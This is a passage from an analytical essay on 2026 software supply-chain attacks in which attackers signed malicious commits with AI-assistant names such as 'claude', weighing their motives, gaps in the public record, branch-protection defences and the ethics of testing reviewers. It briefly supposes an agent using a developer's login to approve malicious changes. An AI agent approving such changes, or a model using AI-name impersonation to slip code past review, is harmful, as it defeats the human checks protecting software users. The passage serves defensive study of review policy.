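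This group could easily have exploited a rule that relaxed review for any one of these names. The group could also easily have exploited a rule that relaxed review for everything without an AI or bot name, since it had already impersonated a human developer.

The attackers behind the later "claude" campaigns may have used the name because it was already in the material they copied, without knowing whether it had ever fooled anyone. The three campaigns therefore shouldn't be counted as three independent judgements that an AI's name is the best disguise. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the keyv worm was largely based on code TeamPCP had published for anyone to use. JFrog could not match IronWorm's code to any known malware, but IronWorm's commit messages were the same as those in earlier attacks of this family.

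The attackers' motives are also uncertain. They may have thought that developers skim automated commits, as Aguirre believes, or they may have wanted to confuse investigators or avoid using a name that could be traced to them. Only the first motive is relevant to how closely people review AI-written code.

The public record also leaves out the attacks that would test the model best. A reviewer who rejects a malicious pull request may mistake it for a bad patch and never report an attack, and if she approves one, nobody may discover it for years unless the code does something noticeable. The attacks of 2026 became public quickly because the malware stole credentials from many people at once and companies were scanning new packages for that sort of behaviour, regardless of the author's name.

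Checking AI-written pull requests more or less closely than human-written ones would have changed little in Megalodon, the SAP attack or the first hour of the keyv attack, because the attackers didn't submit pull requests. Requiring approval for every change to the main branch and the release workflows would have been a bigger obstacle. That might still have failed if the attackers had stolen a second account that could approve changes, or if an agent with a developer's login had approved them.

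Planting malicious changes under different labels would test the model directly, but it is hard to do ethically. The Minnesota researchers didn't ask the kernel maintainers for permission, and Greg Kroah-Hartman responded by banning contributions from the whole university. Repeating the experiment with AI labels would require a project's consent, and the reviewers would then know that some changes might be fake.
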